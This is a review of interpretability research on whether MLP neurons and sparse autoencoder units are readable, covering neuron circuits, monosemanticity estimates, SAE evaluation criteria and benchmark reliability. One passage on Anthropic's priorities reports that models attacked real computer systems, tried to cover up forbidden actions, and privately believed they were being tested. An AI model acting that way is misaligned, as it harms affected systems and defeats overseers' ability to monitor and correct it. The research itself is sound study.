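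A better way of scoring neurons closed the remaining gap. The score multiplies the change in a neuron's value between the two sentences by the neuron's estimated effect on the verb. Arora and colleagues estimate this effect with a simplified copy of the model, which holds the nonlinear parts fixed at their values for the given sentence. They run the final tests on the original model.

The researchers then traced how the chat version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. In most of 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the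 capital to the state.

The groups have clearer meanings than the individual neurons in them. For example, one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them. The mechanism also involves attention. In "The athlete that the managers like", attention has to carry the information that "athlete" is singular to the end of the phrase, because an MLP works on each token separately.

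The study's comparison covers SAEs from Llama Scope, the collection in which Ronge and colleagues found their mislabeled coffee units, and, for two of Google's models, SAEs from Gemma Scope. Better SAEs might produce smaller circuits, but the study establishes that researchers can no longer claim SAEs give sparser circuits without comparing them against the right neurons.

### One main job for most sides

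A short circuit could still consist of neurons that each do several unrelated things. The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire released in October 2026. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron sides had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2% to 4%.

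Far fewer neurons appeared interpretable in 2023. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. But the models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the difference does not measure progress in any one of them.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in Qwen fires on the Titanic and, more weakly, on other sea voyages and steam engines, so including weak firings adds related topics. Cammarata says that in small samples limited to strong firings, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, and advises against relying on any single score.

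A harder case is what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts such extensions as related because each step makes sense. But a long enough series of sensible steps can connect almost any two things, so this criterion needs either a limit on the number of steps or evidence from training that the neuron took them. Under this criterion, Ronge and colleagues' SAE unit for "coff" might also have a single function, covering both coffee and coffins.

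Cammarata's strongest evidence concerns Inception v1, the image classifier in which one neuron responds to cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a later version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why the original layer was hard to interpret. Cammarata also argues that people misread the famous circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into dog neurons, since no later neuron recovers the car from that combination.

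Some researchers were unimpressed by the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), relaying reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's objection and Cammarata's estimate can both be right, because knowing what each part responds to is much less than knowing how the parts work together.

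### Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts in every layer and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

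They also grouped each neuron's firings into "modes" by which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Their example of an exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Counting modes is close to the computational definition of a feature, since topics that the model processes the same way belong to one mode, even if they seem unrelated to a reader.

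To test whether people could describe the neurons, research agents ran experiments on them and wrote labels. From a label, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text, and vague labels score well on it for SAE units too. In one harder test, a model used a neuron's label to predict its strong firings token by token. After the neuron was ablated, these predictions undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo at best. In another, models used only the labels to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which vague labels would be unlikely to help with.

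testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all such results depend on the texts used. Interpretability matters most where a model behaves unexpectedly, so the reply proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. The synthesized texts are a small step beyond ordinary data, but they were written to fit the labels, so they could not reveal a role that nobody had noticed.

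### The neuron that adds "John"

Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues consider both a neuron's inputs and its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) focuses on what the neuron adds. Its example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts on which this neuron fires does not mention John. The gate is open only when the neuron's value is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of $-w_j$.

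Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate neurons' output vectors into words. The lens estimates how small changes at one layer affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. They find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also move neurons' outputs to other layers and find that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

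The 1% figure is a share of cases, and it depends on the lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy estimates to the J-lens average, and described an improved version that mostly discards them. The lens could also miss a part of $w_j$ that has no clear translation into words. The figure is therefore good evidence that a neuron rarely promotes two unrelated sets of words, but weaker evidence that its output contains nothing else.

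Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be readable at the level of neurons even when it is spread across many of them, which researchers had taken as a sign that it was unreadable.

### More neurons per token in larger models

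Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model must keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no separate experts and use every MLP neuron on every token. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow, but the number rises:

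| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, which together give the twentyfold rise. With 62 layers, the largest Gemma needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token.

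The reply also qualifies the figure of 7.8% of neurons kept for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%. Ranking all active neurons together lowers it to 12% for the same rise in loss. The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

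Even these counts may be too low for large models. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that measures of this kind can understate the damage to a larger model. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 might change its predictions only a little, because the remaining 5% could be enough for the most common ones, while the same damage to GPT-2 might be obvious. If so, a 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to more damage in a larger model, and the number of neurons that matter grows faster with model size than the table shows.

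These results are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. They counted the neurons behind one choice between two verb forms and left the others at their averages, while inneratom-ai counted those needed for all of a model's predictions and set the others to zero. Cammarata's 90% figure could also be right, since a token could need 286,000 neurons that each have one function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test Cammarata's claim.

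### Three questions about a neuron

The two camps often disagree because they measure different things:

| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a neuron fire? | Labels detect its firings with 95% accuracy against random text | What the neuron adds to the residual stream |
| What does it add? | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer | Whether the texts that trigger it are related |
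| How many does a token need? | From 14,000 to 286,000 in Gemma 3 | Whether each one is understandable |

Judging a neuron by its inputs can give a different answer from judging it by its output. The "John" neuron responds to both password cracking and the Bible, which is what researchers used to mean by polysemantic, but its output does a single job. Conversely, a neuron could fire only on texts about coffee but add a vector that promotes both "coffee" and "Tuesday". Cammarata's "one main job" doesn't distinguish between inputs and output, so a critic who lists unrelated inputs and a defender who points to a single output may both be right about the same neuron.

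### What is left for SAEs

If neurons are this readable, training an SAE on an MLP needs a justification. Arora and colleagues ask that every new dictionary method be compared with neurons. Neurons need no further training and leave no part of the MLP's output unexplained. They also don't depend on an SAE's random seed, although retraining the model would still produce different neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

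In the residual stream, however, coordinates are not neurons. Most of the SAEs in the best-known studies, including Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, describe activation vectors there. Such a vector is exactly the sum of the token's initial vector, the outputs of earlier attention blocks and the contributions of all earlier neurons. But this sum may have hundreds of thousands of terms, whereas the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs approximate the vector with fewer than 300 units.

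Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a model near full capacity to compress many components into the residual stream, where space is most needed, but not into the MLP neurons. She argues that compression in the neurons would add too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the compression saved. She also cites as evidence a Goodfire method for decomposing a model's parameters, which found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If she is right, readable neurons don't show that residual-stream SAEs are unnecessary. They also don't show that those SAEs find the right components. Bushnaq questions whether a model's features have to form a dictionary.

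### Anthropic's change of priorities

The computational definition suits the aim of breaking a model down completely and explaining how its parts interact. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued this aim for years. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Nanda and colleagues had reported a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

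Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but most of the reasons for the decision concern urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons would apply even if every neuron had one clear job, so the decision is weak evidence about whether a complete decomposition exists. It does show that a leading team no longer expects one in time for its most pressing work.

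One newer tool does not use components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The description replaces an SAE's code. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with independent methods. A natural language autoencoder can describe any number of activation vectors without producing a list of the model's features.

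## A feature as part of a dictionary fit for explanation

An explanation of a model's output that lists the active SAE units depends on the whole dictionary. A good unit for coffee can still mislead if another coffee unit often fires in its place, or if the dictionary has no unit for tea. Zhang and Wang therefore define a goal for the whole set, which they call an "atomic interpretable unit basis", meaning a set of units that an explanation can name one by one without splitting any of them.

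They illustrate the problem with a syllogism about Socrates. An explanation that attributes the model's answer to the token "Socrates" is ambiguous, because the reader can't tell whether the token mattered as a person's name, as the subject of a premise or as a capitalized word.

### Five criteria

Zhang and Wang want units and concepts to correspond one to one. Imagine an arrow between each unit and every concept it represents, and suppose the concepts are Arabic script, DNA and coffee. The correspondence can fail in four ways, and ruling out each one gives a criterion:

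| Criterion | Condition | Arrows that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Each unit has at most one concept | Unit 1 to Arabic script, unit 1 to DNA |
| No dead units | Each unit has at least one concept | Unit 4 to nothing |
| Non-redundancy | Each concept has at most one unit | Coffee to unit 3, coffee to unit 5 |
| Completeness | Each concept has at least one unit | DNA to nothing |

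The fifth criterion, few active units per input, is there because readers need explanations short enough to use. Even a dictionary with a perfect correspondence could activate a thousand units on one token, and an explanation with that many terms would be too long for anyone to use.

The width also matters, because the first four criteria can hold together only if the number of units equals the number of concepts. If there are three concepts and only two units, one unit must represent two concepts to cover them all. If there are four units, either one unit represents no concept or two represent the same one.

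Zhang and Wang state these conditions in terms of mappings. They equate non-redundancy with an injective mapping from units to concepts, in which no two units map to the same concept. They equate monosemanticity with an injective mapping from concepts to units, in which no two concepts map to the same unit. But a mapping gives every starting point exactly one end, so a mapping from units to concepts already assumes that each unit has exactly one concept, which is part of what the criteria are supposed to require. Arrows avoid this circularity because a unit can have several arrows or none, and the criteria stay the same.

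### When nobody has the list of concepts

The criteria can be applied only after someone specifies a list of concepts. Take an SAE with seven units, one for each day of the week. If the list contains the seven days, the units match it perfectly. If the list contains only "day of the week", the seven units are redundant. If the list separates the morning of each day from the evening, every unit corresponds to at least two concepts. Zhang and Wang accept that the concepts must be fixed at a stated level of detail, and that for a real language model nobody observes either the full list or all the arrows.

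The arrows also depend on which part of a unit represents the concept. Zhang and Wang describe two units of a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M. Unit 41902 fires on "the", and unit 46571 fires on possessive forms such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. On 18 prompts where neither unit normally fires, adding either direction raised the logit of the same chosen token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. The units therefore represent different concepts if we judge them by when they fire, but look like duplicates if we judge them by their effects.

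Zhang and Wang count such pairs as redundant because they take the decoder direction to carry the meaning, and they call the pattern "feature sharding". They add that the sparsity penalty already removes duplicate encoder vectors, since merging two units that always fire together lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. But training doesn't always remove these duplicates, as the many near-identical encoder vectors in Nanda's replication show. A comparison of 95,206 pairs of units gives better support for the decoder measure, as pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar labels (rank correlation 0.42).

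The case for some criteria is also stronger than for others. If a unit represents both Arabic script and DNA, its firing is ambiguous. But if two coffee units receive 0.3 and 0.2 of the credit for an output, a reader who knows both labels can add the two shares. Redundancy makes explanations longer and makes it easier to underestimate a concept's importance, but it doesn't make explanations ambiguous. Having one unit per concept is therefore convenient for explanation but not strictly necessary.

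### Dominance

An average over all units can hide problems in the few that matter most, so Zhang and Wang weight units by their dominance. The dominance of unit $i$ on an input is its share of the total unit activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} |f_j(x)|}$$

They rank units by the average of this share over many inputs.

The formula has no term for the length of the decoder direction, so rescaling a unit changes its dominance. For example, if three units with decoder directions of length one have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Dividing the first unit's activation by six and making its decoder direction six times as long leaves the reconstruction identical, but the activations become 1, 3 and 1, and the shares become 20%, 60% and 20%. Using $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ in place of $f_i(x)$ restores the original shares. Zhang and Wang's benchmark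 includes ReLU SAEs of the type that Templeton and colleagues trained, which do not constrain these lengths, so the ranking is meaningful for those SAEs only after this correction.

Even with fixed lengths, dominance describes the SAE's code and is a weak guide to the model's computation. Two units with opposite decoder directions and equal activations can each have a 50% share even though their contributions cancel out. In Templeton and colleagues' ablation tests, a unit's activation was also a poor guide to its effect. Zhang and Wang go beyond what they measured when they describe dominant units as those "contributing most to model computation".

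Across their SAEs, the ten units that fire most often, out of thousands, have a median share of 7.8%, and the middle half of SAEs falls between 3.8% and 12.4%. A share of 7.8% can come from frequent firing alone, without any unusually large activations. If 50 units are active in equal amounts on every input, and ten of them are always on, those ten have a share of 20%. This also helps explain why the share differs between architectures. Matryoshka SAEs, which have a median L0 of 50, have a top-ten share of 17.7%, while Gated SAEs, with a median L0 of 1,383, have 1.1%.

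It also makes less surprising their finding that sparser SAEs have higher dominance in many architectures. They suggest that sparsity may concentrate the computation in a few units instead of spreading it out as it should. But if $k$ active units share the total equally, each has a share of $1/k$, so halving $k$ doubles every share. Showing concentration would require comparing each unit's share with $1/k$.

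### Ranking three passages

Zhang and Wang's score for monosemanticity is DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). They drop units that fire in fewer than 80 of the sampled passages, sort the rest by average dominance, and pick 20 from each quarter. For each unit picked, they give the language model Mistral 7B the 20 passages with the highest activations, without the values, and prompt it to write a label. The instructions limit labels to 15 words, but the labels averaged about 23.

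The same model then receives the label and three new passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the unit's range, and ranks them by how strongly the unit should fire. The score is the share of 20 such rankings it gets entirely right. Random guessing would score about 17% on average.

Ranking tests whether a label distinguishes a unit's strong triggers from its moderate ones. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial units and, for each, a false label that swapped its strong and moderate triggers. DAME, which uses ranking, scored the correct label higher for all 80 units, while measures based only on whether the unit fires did so for at most 22.

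In the main comparison, the most dominant quarter of units scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap is statistically clear, and 65% of SAEs showed it, but it amounts to less than half a question in 20. It also varies by architecture:

| Architecture | Score of the dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
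| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

The gap shrinks and then reverses as L0 rises. Zhang and Wang think that when so many units are active, no unit's share is large enough for dominance to mean much. They tested this on artificial data with 128 known concepts, controlling sparsity directly. Dominant units were significantly less specific to one concept in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs, as their explanation predicts, but in only 3 of 15 Gated ones. The gap was also reversed in the SAEs they trained on GPT-2, where dominant units scored 65.3% and the other quarters about 62.5%.

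A unit can get a low score even if it has only one concept. A unit that fires only on Arabic script may fire more strongly on some letters for reasons that no short label captures, so it would score badly on ranking. A unit with two unrelated triggers can also score well if its label lists both. Zhang and Wang concede that the score measures how well a label predicts a unit's behavior, not how many concepts the unit has. The artificial data are therefore better evidence for their conclusion, because the concepts there are known.

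Dominant units are also more redundant. Two units count as a redundant pair if their decoder similarity is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, units in the dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many redundant pairs, on average, as active units overall.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs, contains eight metrics that score whole SAEs. Zhang and Wang match each one with their criteria:

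| Metric | Question | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict well from reconstructions? | Completeness |
| Automated labeling | Does a written label predict when the unit fires? | Monosemanticity |
| Sparse probing | Can a few units predict a known property? | Completeness, monosemanticity |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does ablating units for gender stop a biased probe from using gender to predict profession? | Completeness, monosemanticity |
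| Absorption | Does the unit for a letter miss some words that start with it? | Non-redundancy, monosemanticity |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does ablating the units for one class leave probes for the other classes intact? | Non-redundancy, monosemanticity |
| RAVEL | Can swapping units change a city's country and leave its language alone? | Non-redundancy, monosemanticity |
| Unlearning | Can ablation remove dangerous knowledge and spare the rest? | All three |

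Absorption involves two criteria because the unit for "short" also carries part of "starts with S", and "starts with S" is spread over several units.

The match is partly a hypothesis, and Zhang and Wang tested it on 246 SAEs. For sparse probing, SCR and absorption, the proposed pairs of criteria predicted the scores only modestly, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.46. But completeness alone had a correlation of 0.77 with TPP and 0.97 with RAVEL. An SAE has to reconstruct the information about a city before anyone can edit it, so a high RAVEL score is mostly evidence of good reconstruction. This matters when choosing an SAE because, among those with 4,096 units, the ones that scored better on completeness tended to have worse labeling scores.

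Some of the metrics are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports five runs of SAEBench tests on the same Gemma Scope SAE, with only the random seed changed. Automated labeling averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But TPP with 50 ablated units averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so the scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole average score, for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 ablated units, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training, which would wrongly imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

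Researchers mostly use such benchmarks to compare similar designs, and the benchmarks did worse at this. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first few units must reconstruct $x$ by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. With three seeds per variant, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, the best variant differed with each seed. Apart from the reconstruction scores, the most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

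### Good labels for an untrained network

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. If features are supposed to be something a model learned, SAEs for an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model and on several versions with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the model's learned token vectors and randomized everything else. As a control, they fed a trained model random vectors in place of its token vectors, drawing a new one each time a token appeared.

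Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 units from each SAE and then judge whether marked tokens were the ones that activated the unit. They scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The control stayed near 0.5. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized networks overlapped across layers.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives each token a recognizable vector, so an SAE can find units that fire on "small" or "papers", which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, while units in the random models tended to keep firing on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had units that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

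Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that labeling scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found lower scores for random networks in their smallest model, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Another earlier study found that SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because words are already rare, meaningful items before any network processes them.

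What the experiment refutes depends on the definition of a feature. A unit in a random network that fires only on "small" is monosemantic, and it counts as a feature if a feature is a set of inputs that people can describe. It fails to count only if a feature has to be part of what the model learned to compute, which the labeling score did not test. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs for trained models find nothing beyond features of this kind.

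### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. In one baseline, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE. In another, the encoder vectors stay random. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

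The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for labeling and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, and explained 79% of the variance against 85%. But these SAEs are much less random than they sound, because their units had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

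Fully freezing the decoder lowered explained variance to 58% and RAVEL scores to between 0.57 and 0.62, but it did not lower accuracy in single-unit probing. In one comparison, the best single unit predicted a property with an accuracy of 0.70 whether the decoder directions were trained or random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 units will track almost any property by chance.

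### Knockoffs

Testing many units at once creates a multiple testing problem. If a researcher tests 32,768 units for a link with sentiment and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, about 1,600 will pass even if none is linked to sentiment. Enkhbayar (2025) applies a method that limits the share of false discoveries in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*

The method makes a fake partner, or knockoff, for every unit. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other units as the originals do, but they are generated without looking at the sentiment of the texts. A classifier then predicts sentiment from the real and fake units together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Each unit gets the statistic

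$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde{\beta}_i|$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight of the real unit and $\tilde{\beta}_i$ that of its knockoff. If the unit is useless, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to the fake, so $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of units at or below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones are at or above $t$. The method selects every unit with $W_i \geq t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

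$$\frac{1 + \text{number of units with } W_i \leq -t}{\text{number of units with } W_i \geq t} \leq q$$

Here $q$ is the accepted share of false discoveries.

Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 units for Pythia 70M, 4,096 sentences from movie reviews and a $q$ of 10%. Estimating correlations between all the units would have required far more sentences, so the test covered only the 512 with the highest average activation. It selected 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 units had a value of −0.158 or lower.

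Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 units carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The method doesn't support the second claim, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It also tests whether a unit adds information beyond the other 511, so two identical sentiment units could both be left out because each is redundant given the other. A unit for Arabic script would be left out too, because it doesn't help with English movie reviews. "Real" in the paper's title therefore means useful for this task, given the other units. Enkhbayar also treats units with strongly negative values as misleading, but useless units produce negative values by chance, and the method relies on this.

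The 10% limit is an average over repetitions, and it holds exactly only if the knockoffs imitate the units faithfully. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but unit activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The knockoffs are therefore easy to tell from the originals, and the true error rate could be higher than 10%. A test on artificial data with known answers would show how much higher.

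### Benchmarks with known components

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such data on a large scale. Its activation vectors are sparse sums of 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions are active often, but most are rare. About two thirds of the directions form trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and never at the same time as a sibling. The SAEs have 4,096 units, fewer than the number of true directions, as is probably also the case for SAEs trained on language models. Because the true directions and their activations are known, the benchmark can score how closely the decoder directions match the true ones and how well the units match them in when they are active.

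Which SAE is best depends on the criterion. Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true directions, despite poor reconstructions, but no architecture recovered all of them. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose units one at a time, each time picking the best match to what the previous units left unexplained. They reconstructed well but had not learned the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think these SAEs reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between directions. Using reconstruction to measure completeness would therefore favor the SAE that recovers the true directions less well.

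Korznikov and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in a simpler setting, with 3,200 independent directions in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number of active units across a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, although all explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered directions were mostly the common ones, as the theory of atoms predicts.

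These data have unusually many active directions for their number of dimensions. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, each with a strength near 1, the interference along an inactive direction has a standard deviation of about 0.45. In *SynthSAEBench*, it is about 0.21 before adjusting for the strength of the components. The very low recovery rates may therefore be weak evidence about language models, where nobody knows the density of active directions. The experiment does show that an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance while finding almost none of the right directions.

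Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails on data that really are sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model. But success on such data wouldn't show that language models are built this way.

Researchers can also use known components to check the evaluations themselves. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on the *SynthSAEBench* data and compared their scores on adapted SAEBench tests with how well they had recovered the true components. When SCR ablated many units, SAEs that had recovered the components better got lower scores. Automated labeling and RAVEL couldn't be checked this way because the artificial components have no meaning to put into words.
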